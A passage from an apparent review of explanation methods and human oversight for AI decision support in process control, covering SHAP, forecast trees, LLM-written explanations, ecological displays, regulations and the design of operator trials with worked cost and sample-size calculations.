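
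In the published example, the optimiser lowers the pressure from 125 to 122 bar:

| Change since the earlier operating point | Effect on the recommended pressure |
|---|---|
| Target product size 10 micrometres coarser | −3.5 bar |
| Coarser feed | +0.5 bar |
| **Total** | **−3 bar** |

A lower throughput target accounts for a small cut in speed. The developers altered the published values for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.

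An operator can check this explanation against what they know. If nobody meant to change the product target, the operator can tell from the −3.5 bar that the entry was a mistake. A display could also show the same model's forecast for the old pressure of 125 bar.

The method does not cover solutions at an operating limit. If the best pressure would be 130 bar but the machine allows only 125, the slope of L at 125 is not zero, so the formula does not apply. A slightly coarser feed would leave the recommendation at 125. The right explanation would then be that the pressure is at its limit, which the operator needs to know. The developers left this case to future work.

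### Explanations that look ahead

Forecasts can explain a controller's choice by showing where it leads. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, apply this idea to traffic lights at a simulated crossroads. Every five seconds, a controller trained by reinforcement learning recommends which lanes should have a green light, and a human operator can follow or override it. Their method, SPOT, builds a tree of possible futures:

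1. Draw 100 actions at random, using the probabilities that the controller assigns to them in the current state.
2. Group identical actions, and simulate each distinct one to find the state it leads to.
3. Repeat from each new state until the tree is three actions deep, or 15 seconds ahead.

The software follows the most frequent branch and the most frequent alternative, and compares how queues, waiting times and other quantities change along each. It then summarises the comparison for the operator as TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

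To test the method, Gozlan and Goldman stopped a car on one approach, too far back for the sensors to detect the queue behind it. The controller's inputs still looked normal, and SHAP could only attribute the controller's choice to those inputs. Ten seconds after the blockage began, SPOT recommended INTERVENE because a different green light would lead to less waiting, even though the controller strongly favoured its original choice.

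This advantage may be smaller in a real plant. The simulator that produced the forecasts also contained the stopped car, so the forecasts could reflect its effects. But a plant's forecasting model would not include a leak that nobody had noticed. Drawing actions at random can also miss a good one, because an action with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 draws. Simulating every permitted action would avoid this. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet tested whether the summaries help operators, and a few example decisions do not show how often INTERVENE is right.

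Even so, a forecast can show when trouble will come under each possible action, which an attribution for a single moment cannot.

### Explanations written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to turn such numbers into sentences. In the grinding study, GPT-5 wrote the text while the optimiser supplied the settings and the attributions. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a language model turned sensor readings into step-by-step guidance, such as changes of 5% with 30-second pauses. It also flagged impossible readings such as negative flow.

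Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, uses the language model only to word the explanation. Statistical detectors classify the cause of an unusual reading as a change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. The language model receives that classification and the evidence, and writes a short explanation. The software then rejects any text that names a different cause, contains a number absent from the evidence, or recommends a check that does not fit the cause. It also checks the text for format, contradictions and length. If the text fails a check or the model does not respond, the operator sees a fixed template instead.

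Four small models produced texts that passed the rules in 1,296 of 1,300 cases. Klymenko rated 50 of these and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The rules cannot catch every error. Two texts gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, but in the evidence that number was the time between the first sign of trouble and the detectors' decision. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted text for those incidents gave the wrong cause, as the rules required.

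Letting the language models choose the cause would have been worse, because they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors given the same evidence. This agrees with Kim's finding that a small classifier did better alone than with a language model above it. Klymenko used simulated incidents and did not test larger commercial models, which might do better.

Detail also trades off against speed. The smallest model took 0.23 seconds but quoted a measurement in only 14% of its texts. The largest did so in 65% but took about 15 seconds. Klymenko suggests showing the template at once and replacing it when the fuller text is ready.

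An explanation can get every number right and still defend a wrong action. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) examines software that adjusts electricity generation to records of German demand. Three language models, all since superseded, wrote a sentence to explain each adjustment. For each model, the researchers selected 20 cases in which the software had moved generation the wrong way, which they defined as cases where demand then moved in the other direction and the software's own planner had ranked an opposite action higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The justifications described the action as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast.

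The figure of 80% to 95% is therefore the share of selected wrong actions for which a model wrote a fluent justification. It is not the error rate of explanations in normal use, and it does not measure how many operators would be misled, because no operators took part. Raval and colleagues have no full record of how they selected the cases. They asked the language models why the software chose the action, which presumes that the software had a good reason. They also did not show the models the planner's ranking.

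Developers could address this by giving the language model the score of the next-best action and requiring it to compare that action with the chosen one. Raval and colleagues proposed such a comparison but did not test it. A display could also show both scores, so that operators could see how the planner rated each action however the language model worded its explanation.

### Displaying the limits of the process

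In ecological interface design, the display shows the limits that physics and equipment place on the process, rather than explaining a model, and the operator works out what to do. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced this approach in the early 1990s for process control.

Designers start with an abstraction hierarchy, a description of the plant at five levels. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, explain that each level shows how the plant achieves what is on the level above, and why it needs what is on the level below. For the methanol tank, the levels might be:

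| Level | Methanol tank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply methanol without damaging the tank |
| Physical laws | Pressure depends on the mass of nitrogen and the volume of the gas space |
| Processes | Feeding nitrogen and pumping methanol |
| Components | Valve, pump, primary and backup supplies |
| Physical state | Valve opening, pump speed, liquid level |

The display could plot the mass of nitrogen against the volume of the gas space. By the gas law, each pressure is a straight line through the origin, so the safe range is a narrow band between two lines. At a volume of 100 cubic metres, the band runs from 114.4 to 116.0 kg. Pumping out methanol moves the tank's position to the right, and adding nitrogen moves it up. If the nitrogen stops, the operator can see the position drifting towards the edge of the band and that either adding nitrogen or slowing the pump would help, without the display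 needing a list of possible faults. The display can also reveal a bad flow meter, because the pressure calculated from the flow would stop matching the measured pressure.

Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, review the experiments and conclude that ecological displays have greatly improved performance where physical laws set the limits, as in process control. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, found a narrower benefit when they tested ecological displays against two conventional types with six licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale reactor simulator. The ecological displays helped with events that the plant's procedures did not cover, but only in the minutes before the first alarm. After the alarm, and in events that the procedures did cover, the differences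 were negligible. Theory had predicted a benefit after the alarm as well, and six crews are too few to rule out a small one.

Showing operators the limits on their options can also avoid some of the harm that wrong advice does. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) asked eight pilots to fly around bad weather in a simulator. One display recommended a route, one showed the limits on possible routes, and one was a plain map. In 16 situations that the software could not handle, pilots chose the best route 6 times with the recommendation and 14 times with the limits display, the same as with the plain map. Some pilots found the limits display hard to learn and tiring to use.

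The pilots still preferred the recommendation, even when new bad weather across the suggested route made it plainly wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the grinding experts' wish to see the recommendation first, because people may like a display that leads them to worse decisions.

A display can combine advice with limits. Borst and colleagues had 16 participants supervise automated advice for keeping aircraft apart, on a screen that showed which speeds and headings would bring two aircraft too close. Errors in the position data sometimes made the advice wrong. Adding explicit links between each danger zone and the aircraft that caused it helped participants find these errors in complex traffic. But the links also seemed to encourage them to take over from the automation whether or not the advice was wrong. An operator who did the same with the methanol tank could spend the two minutes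 replacing a good recommendation.

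## Human review and domain expertise

Developers of decision-support systems often promise human-in-the-loop review, in which a person reviews the advice before it takes effect. The term can refer to three different jobs, and success at one is not evidence of success at the others.

### Three kinds of review

Engineers check a model before anyone relies on it. An operator judges a single piece of advice during an upset. A supervisor or specialist makes decisions beyond the operator's authority, such as whether to keep running outside an approved limit.

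| Reviewer | Time available | Evidence needed | Errors the review can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, before use | Weeks or months | Many test cases with known answers, including failed sensors | A wrong physical relationship, reliance on one sensor, unsafe advice in the cases tested |
| Operator, during an upset | Seconds to minutes | Readings from other instruments, and knowledge of today's repairs and orders | Advice that does not fit the present state of the plant |
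| Supervisor or specialist | Minutes to days | The operator's evidence, maintenance history, and the cost and risk of each option | A misread ambiguous case, or a risk the operator may not accept alone |

An engineer who approves a model in March cannot know that a flow sensor will stick in June. The operator on shift in June may notice the fault, but sees too few cases to discover that the model is wrong one time in twenty. A specialist could identify both problems, but not in the two minutes available when a methanol tank is nearly full.

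The engineers' approval can also go out of date. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, and advise owners to keep validating their models.

### A failure or a new product

Domain expertise is most useful when the data alone cannot answer a question. For example, in a cold rolling mill, which squeezes steel strip between rolls to make it thinner, motor current, torque and force all change both when the mill starts a new product and when a bearing fails. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, trained four standard anomaly detectors on data from a mill's main product. The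 detectors tended to flag both new products and a real failure. Retraining a detector after every change would stop the false alarms, but it might then learn to treat a failing bearing as normal.

Their method leaves this decision to an expert:

1. A detector looks for a lasting change in the readings.
2. The software retrains the anomaly model on batches of 50 readings taken after the change.
3. It plots the SHAP values for each batch, so that the expert can see whether the model has started to use a sensor differently.
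4. If the change conflicts with what the expert knows about the machine, the expert looks at the raw signals and at records such as recent bearing replacements, and decides whether to stop the mill.

The test used 10,000 readings from a simulated mill with four pairs of rolls, covering four products and one bearing failure. The detector flagged each change 10 to 50 readings late. An expert from the steelworks had named current and torque as the best signs of bearing wear, and the median SHAP values for both fell at the damaged rolls when the failure began. They did not fall this way for the new products.

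The expert's knowledge narrowed the search to two kinds of measurement. When the researchers instead ran an automatic detector on the SHAP values, it also reported torque changes at two healthy pairs of rolls, probably false alarms. In a real mill, the expert would also have the production schedule and might find the answer there faster than in any plot.

One expert from the steelworks confirmed that the results were correct, but the study did not compare experts' decisions with and without the SHAP plots, so it does not show whether the plots improved those decisions. The method requires someone to label readings as normal or anomalous after each change, at least for the first batch. During the failure, 77.4% of readings were anomalies, compared with 6% to 12.6% for the four products, so a person who could supply those labels would already have a strong hint that the bearing was failing.

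### Choosing a fusion experiment

Physicists reviewing fusion experiments have more time than operators and a firmer standard for judging attributions. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. Facilities typically fire 5 to 10 shots a day, on a few days a year, so a wasted shot uses up scarce experimental time. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) presents software that proposes settings for five features of the laser pulse.

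Two physicists first compared 100 pairs of settings and chose the more promising one in each pair, which took about an hour. The software then proposed two candidates for each shot. One came only from a model of earlier experiments, and the other also took account of the physicists' preferences. For each candidate, the physicists saw the predicted energy yield, its uncertainty, and attributions from SHAP and LIME. They checked whether the attributions agreed with the known physics of how strongly the yield should respond to each feature of the pulse, then accepted or overrode the candidate. The published procedure has no step for rejecting both candidates, so overriding one means choosing the other.

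A mismatch between feature attributions and known physics is a good reason to doubt the model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right, since it can rely on the right feature and still predict the wrong best setting. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also suggest that differences between SHAP and LIME give experts complementary views. But the two methods measure different things, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

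In simulation, the system found the best settings in 4 shots, compared with 9 for the other methods. The other methods used different models or different ways of combining the model with preferences, and nobody ran the system without its explanations. The study therefore shows that the whole system performed better, but not whether SHAP or LIME improved any physicist's choice.

It does offer some evidence that expertise helps when it goes directly into the calculation. In further tests with simulated experts, preferences that were right 75% of the time usually gave better results than random ones. The software also limits the damage from mistaken preferences by giving them the weight

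w = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₑ² + γt²σₘ²)

Here σₘ² is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's prediction, σₑ² is the variance of the prediction based on the experts' preferences, t is the current step number, and γ is 0.1. If the two variances are equal, the experts' weight falls from 48% at the first step to 8% at the tenth.

This rule makes sense when every shot adds data about the same question, but it would work poorly in a control room, where the operator's most valuable knowledge is often about something new, such as an instrument that failed an hour ago.

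### When the flow sensor fails

Suppose the nitrogen flow sensor on a nearly full methanol tank sticks at zero while nitrogen keeps flowing normally. The automatic controller uses the pressure sensor and holds the pressure steady. But the decision support system relies on the flow reading, so it forecasts low pressure, diagnoses a control valve fault, and advises the operator to turn off automatic control and admit 5.6 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour by hand. SHAP attributes almost the whole forecast to low nitrogen flow.

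The attribution is correct for the model and seems to support the advice, but both rest on the same false reading. If the operator follows the advice, 5.6 cubic metres of nitrogen enter each hour while the pump removes only 4 cubic metres of methanol. With a gas space of 20 cubic metres, the pressure exceeds its safe range in about five minutes.

To catch this error, the operator needs evidence that does not come from the failed sensor. The tank pressure provides that evidence, because it stays level instead of falling by more than 300 pascals a minute. The model may also use the pressure, which does no harm as long as the operator reads it directly and the pressure sensor works. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output this way, using other sensors, such as those for vibration, temperature and voltage, or their own senses.

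Operators can check a forecast against readings from the plant more easily than they can check an attribution. If "Pressure will leave its safe range in 2 minutes" is wrong, the pressure readings start to show it within a minute. "Nitrogen flow: 50 points" describes the model, so nothing that happens in the tank can show it to be false. A technician who reads a gauge on the tank adds new evidence as well as a second opinion, while a supervisor who looks at the same screen adds only the opinion.

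The operator also needs enough time to review the alarm. If the alarm were real, the operator would have two minutes to act, and watching the pressure for one minute would use half of that time. Halving the pump power first would give the operator more time if the alarm were real, and would only reduce production somewhat if it were false. Designers can sometimes make time for review by recommending a step like this, which is safe whether or not the diagnosis is right.

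Reviewers may not be ready to start at once, either. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 papers on the oversight of automated systems. One of the papers reports that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over from an automated car. Control rooms differ from cars, but an operator who needed that long would lose almost a quarter of the two minutes.

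Without practice working unaided, the operator may not know how the pressure should behave when nitrogen stops, or how to control the valve by hand. A study of remote ship monitoring in the same review found that skilled operators were better at managing emergencies with several alarms and at holding back from unnecessary interventions, as the operator should with the failed sensor.

Finally, the operator needs the authority to refuse the advice. If refusing required a supervisor's approval, the approval might come too late. Saghafian and colleagues describe effective oversight as a combination of knowledge and power, in which the overseer understands enough about the system and is able to intervene. Management can weaken that power without changing any rule. If operators have to justify every refusal but never an acceptance, accepting the advice becomes safer for them personally.

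Engineers could have made this review easier by testing the model with zero flow and steady pressure before installing the system. The test would have exposed the model's reliance on one sensor, and they could then have added sensor failure to its list of possible faults.

### Can review become a formality?

An operator may meet all these conditions when a system is new but no longer meet some of them later. Saghafian and colleagues describe what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less closely people watch it and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

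Suppose a system gives advice 200 times a year and is right 98% of the time. An operator who takes a minute to check each recommendation will spend more than three hours a year to find four errors. Skipping the check will almost always seem harmless, but the operator who skips it also loses practice. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI, and navigators have voiced the same worry. The company may still count the operator's approval as a safeguard, even when the operator approves without checking.

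The objection does not show that review is worthless, since one of the four errors could destroy a tank. Defenders of review usually propose training, rotation, or asking operators for their own judgement before they see the advice.

Training has the best support, though most of that support is indirect. CISA and its partners recommend teaching staff to interpret and validate AI output and to know what to do when it is invalid, but they report no test of such training. The ship-monitoring study found that skilled operators had an advantage, but they may have gained their skill through years of work rather than a course. The calculation above suggests that operators who meet only four errors a year need to see many more in a simulator, including cases where a convincing explanation accompanies the wrong advice.

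Under rotation, operators would take turns working without the aid, so that every crew includes people with recent practice. The advantage of skilled operators is a reason to preserve skill, but it does not show that rotation would preserve it, and Saghafian and colleagues do not include rotation in their design recommendations. The plant would also lose any benefit of the aid during unaided shifts. Unaided sessions in a simulator would avoid this loss.

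Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the system's advice addresses both parts of the objection, because they get practice at every decision and a disagreement with the system prompts a check. Both expert studies included something similar. The steel expert named the important measurements as a standard for reading the attributions, and the physicists stated their preferences before the software proposed a shot. But neither study compared this order with showing the advice first.

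The icing experiment gives some indirect support. Inaccurate commands harmed the pilots' performance more than inaccurate descriptions of the icing, which suggests that people catch more errors when they have to choose the action themselves. An operator with a nearly full tank wouldn't have time for a full diagnosis, but the display could show one question before the advice: "Is the tank pressure falling?" In the failed-sensor case, the answer would have exposed the error.

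None of these measures makes an operator's review reliable enough to be the last protection. CISA and its partners also advise owners to install failsafes that return an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. A pressure relief valve would protect the tank even if everyone had accepted the wrong advice.

### What the rules require

Current rules require companies to have human oversight much more often than they require them to show that it works. A company can meet the first requirement by giving a trained person a clear display and a stop button. Meeting the second would require evidence, such as a trial in which operators catch wrong advice.

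**The EU AI Act.** The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
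- stop the system safely

Article 26(2) adds duties for the organisation that uses the system, which *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises as covering the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. Articles 14 and 26(2) therefore cover skill and the power to refuse, but neither explicitly requires enough time for review or evidence independent of the model. The word "effectively" in Article 14 means that a stop button nobody could use in time would not be enough. But the article is a design requirement and sets no test or error rate for the overseers.

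Technical standards may eventually fill in such details. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

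The critical infrastructure category in Annex III, as adopted in 2024, covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system in a waterworks or a power station could therefore be covered, but a formaldehyde factory is not on the list. A related duty already applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems.

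**Autonomous ships.** The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), from the United Nations' International Maritime Organization (IMO), calls for crew and remote operators to be able to interpret a system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. It also calls for them to have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation.

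Several of the code's provisions concern whether these measures work. Ship designers should verify the measures they rely on to reduce risk. Remote operators should help validate the system in realistic scenarios before it receives its certificates. The shipping company should have internal processes to check that its procedures are effective. Systems should keep records for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, which would help investigators find out what an operator could have known. But the code does not specifically call for trials with wrong advice.

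The code is also voluntary for now. It took effect on 1 July 2026, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the expected start of a mandatory version. It applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even with a crew on board. More automation alone does not bring a ship under the code, so it probably would not cover a conventional ship whose navigator only receives advice from a display.

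The guidance on AI in industrial control from CISA and its partners is voluntary. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." It also advises owners to require vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice, and to keep control over when the product's AI features are switched off. That control lets the plant, as well as the individual operator, refuse to use those features.

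**Nuclear plants.** In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published non-binding joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. NUREG-0711, the older guidance that NRC staff use to review the human-factors design of control rooms, is not specific to AI but sets a higher standard of proof. In a step called integrated system validation, crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, and evaluators compare their performance with criteria set in advance. Adding a failed sensor and the wrong advice it causes to those scenarios would directly test the operator's review of that advice.

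## Designing a test of whether explanations help

A simulator run with a failed sensor can show whether a crew catches wrong advice, but not whether the explanation on the screen helped, hindered or made no difference. To find that out, developers have to give operators the same upsets with and without the explanation.

### Choosing the comparison

Four versions of the display cover most of what a developer needs to know:

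- **No aid.** The plant's usual screens and procedures.
- **Advice alone.** The usual screens plus a recommendation, such as "switch to the backup nitrogen supply".
- **Advice with an explanation.** The same recommendation plus the explanation under test, such as a SHAP chart.
- **Advice with plant data.** The same recommendation, with ordinary readings in place of the chart, such as the tank pressure over the last ten minutes.

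| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Advice alone and no aid | Does the advice help? |
| Advice with an explanation and advice alone | Does the explanation add anything? |
| Advice with an explanation and advice with plant data | Is the explanation the best use of the space? |
| Advice with an explanation and no aid | Does the whole system help? |

Comparing the whole system with no aid does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Suppose operators choose the right action in 60% of upsets with no aid, 80% with advice alone and 78% with advice and an explanation. The whole system beats no aid by 18 percentage points, even though adding the explanation lowers accuracy by 2 points.

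*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the simulated formaldehyde plant with four groups. One had the basic display, and the others had increasing support: better alarms, then on-screen procedures, then an AI decision support system. Comparing the last two groups shows what the AI system added, but no group received its recommendations without the accompanying reasons.

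Plain plant data, such as a pressure trend, are a demanding comparison for an explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that an explanation of a model's output contains no information beyond the inputs and the output, so a perfectly rational person who had both would make the same decision without it. Real operators cannot take in every reading or work out how the model responds, so an explanation may still help them, but the test should check whether it helps more than a pressure trend would.

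Extra material may also simply make people pay more attention. To check for this in a study of image recognition, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gave one group maps that showed the eye-catching parts of each picture and had nothing to do with the model.

Each operator can use one version of the display or several. If each operator uses several, differences between people don't affect the comparison, but the order then matters. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered each question without AI, then with advice, then with advice and an explanation or another kind of support. Any improvement at the last step could come partly from seeing the question a third time. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) varied the order among its 48 participants to avoid this problem. In a plant simulator, developers also need to rotate which upset goes with which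 display, because an operator who has already solved an upset will recognise it.

### Measuring decisions and their results

The condition of the plant matters most. For the methanol tank, developers can record whether the pressure left its safe range, how far, and how long it took to return. One goal Amazu and colleagues set was to keep a low-pressure switch from tripping in the first seven minutes after the alarm. Some operators will never recover the plant, so they will have no recovery time. Leaving them out of the average would make the display with the most failures look better than it is.

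The plant can survive a bad decision by luck, so developers also need to record the operator's decisions. They should count decisions on correct and incorrect advice separately. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses the standard terms *misuse* for accepting incorrect advice and *disuse* for rejecting correct advice. The simulator should log what the operator does to the valves and pumps as well as any press of an "accept" button, since an operator can press the button and then do something else. Before the trial, developers have to decide how to score an operator who follows only part of the advice or follows it too late.

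Many experiments ask for a decision before showing the advice and let people revise it afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It makes two further measures possible, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

- **Relative AI reliance.** Among cases where the first choice was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
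- **Relative self-reliance.** Among cases where the first choice was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the first choice.

These measures leave out cases where the operator would have done what the system recommended anyway. But asking for a first choice takes time and may prompt people to check the advice, so a two-step trial could make a display look safer than it would be in a plant that shows the advice at once. Developers should test the procedure the plant will use. The group with no aid can show how often operators would have chosen correctly on their own.

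### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Four instruments are in common use, and Amazu and colleagues used all but SAGAT.

| Instrument | When | What the operator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) | After the run | Rates six aspects of workload | The ratings also reflect how well the run went |
| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | In pauses at random times, with the screens blank | Answers factual questions from memory | It interrupts the run |
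| SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method) | During the run, with the screens visible | Answers one factual question at a time, against a clock | It can add to the workload |
| SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | After the run | Rates ten aspects of the situation and of their own attention and understanding | The ratings rarely match the factual tests |

NASA-TLX covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, usually on scales from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number means more workload on every scale. The raw score is the average of the six. For the weighted score, the operator also picks which aspect contributed more to the workload in each of the 15 possible pairs. *Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures* used the weighted score in cement, traffic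 and power plant control centres.

Suppose an operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 90, 40, 70 and 50, in the order above, and picks the aspects 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1 times. The raw score is 340/6, or about 57. The weighted score is (4 × 80 + 0 × 10 + 5 × 90 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 70 + 1 × 50)/15 = 74. The two versions usually correlate closely, according to *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 1,160 raw questionnaires from staff who monitored simulated patients. Distraction raised the scores, as it should, but people who had done well also reported less workload.

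A lower score can be a bad sign, because an operator who has stopped checking the advice also has less to do. Ratings can also miss effects. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, report two simulator studies for the NRC in which measurements of brain and heart activity sometimes showed differences that the ratings did not.

**SAGAT** questions cover the three parts of situation awareness. For the tank, they might be "Is the pressure rising, falling or steady?", "Why?" and "When will it leave its safe range?" The researchers compare the answers with the true state of the plant. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises asking only clear, relevant questions with a definite right answer.

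**SPAM** uses similar questions but lets the operator look up the answer, so the time taken to answer matters as well as the accuracy. The operator can put off a question until a quieter moment, which can hide the effect of being busy.

**SART** combines its ratings as understanding − (demand − supply), where demand is how much attention the situation requires and supply is how much the operator has available.

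*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared these instruments across 14 systematic reviews. SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART and either of the factual tests. SART may measure confidence and workload instead, and people tend to rate their awareness higher after a run that went well. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, although reviews disagree about whether its pauses affect performance.

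The questions can interfere with a test of advice. If a flow sensor has failed, for example, asking about the tank pressure would reveal the error. Developers should save such questions until after the decision or ask them in separate runs. They should also question every group at the same points. Amazu and colleagues questioned most groups at around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but questioned the group with the AI system right after specific actions, so a difference in awareness between that group and the others could come from the timing.

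### Trust and satisfaction

Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction are easy to run and can show whether operators are likely to switch a system off, but not whether they make better decisions with it. Raees and Papangelis note that people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, and that people who distrust a system may still have to rely on it.

Such answers are a weak guide even to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. Agreement is also a poor guide to good decisions, because people can agree with wrong advice. Preference can mislead too, as it did with the helicopter pilots who liked the route recommendation best.

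Asking people what they think of each recommendation does not solve the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos disagreed more with planted errors than with correct scores. But they revised their own scores about equally often, 21% of the time after seeing planted errors and 17% after seeing correct scores.

### Wrong advice and what it costs

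If the system's advice is always right, any explanation that makes people more likely to follow it will appear to help. The test therefore has to include trials in which the advice is deliberately wrong.

The most realistic way to produce wrong advice is to feed a plausible fault, such as a stuck sensor, into the real system and show operators the resulting recommendation and explanation. Errors that researchers write by hand may be too easy or too hard to spot. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. The trial also needs cases in which the advice looks odd but is right. Otherwise, operators could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

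An invented case shows why right and wrong advice need separate scores. A system gives advice 100 times and is right 90 times. Adding an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 85% to 95% and of wrong advice from 50% to 70%. Accepting wrong advice causes 50 units of harm, and rejecting right advice causes 1.

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76.5 | 85.5 |
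| Right advice rejected | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 | 7 |
| **Correct decisions** | **81.5** | **88.5** |
| **Total cost** | **13.5 × 1 + 5 × 50 = 263.5** | **4.5 × 1 + 7 × 50 = 354.5** |

The explanation increases correct decisions by seven and the total cost by 91. With it, operators reject right advice nine fewer times but accept wrong advice two more times, so it does harm whenever accepting wrong advice costs more than 4.5 times as much as rejecting right advice. Accuracy can rise this way in real experiments too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which tested advice on used-car prices, explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

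Guo and colleagues propose a way to separate the loss caused by following advice too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same number of recommendations but chooses the best ones to accept. We can apply this here by assuming that the operators' own choice always differed from the advice and that the readings would have exposed every error.

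With advice alone, operators accepted 81.5 recommendations and incurred a loss of 263.5. An ideal decision-maker accepting the same number would have accepted only right ones, losing 8.5 for the right ones left out of the 90, so the other 255 came from choosing badly. With the explanation, operators accepted 92.5. Even an ideal decision-maker accepting that many would have had to include 2.5 wrong ones, for a loss of 125, and the remaining 229.5 came from choosing badly. The explanation thus made operators slightly better at choosing which recommendations to accept, but much too willing to accept them. A sensible next step would be to tell operators how often the advice is wrong.

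The same costs show why the trial needs a group with no aid. Operators who rejected all the advice would have a total cost of only 90. Either this system is not good enough to install, or the developers have set the cost of rejecting correct advice too low.

### How many operators

Wrong-advice trials produce little data, because each one gives a single yes or no. Suppose each person has one such trial, and the developers want to detect a rise in the rejection of wrong advice from 50% to 70%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

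n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called the test's power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the result is (1.358 + 0.571)² / 0.04, or about 93 people per group. A fall from 50% to 30%, as in the invented case, needs the same number.

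The study that Amazu and colleagues describe has 92 participants, an average of 23 per group. With groups that small and one wrong-advice trial per participant, the study can reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reaches about 87%. It would miss a real rise to 70% about seven times in ten, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence of no effect.

Developers can give each person several wrong-advice trials, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between them and m is the number of trials per person, the number of people needed is roughly

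93 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

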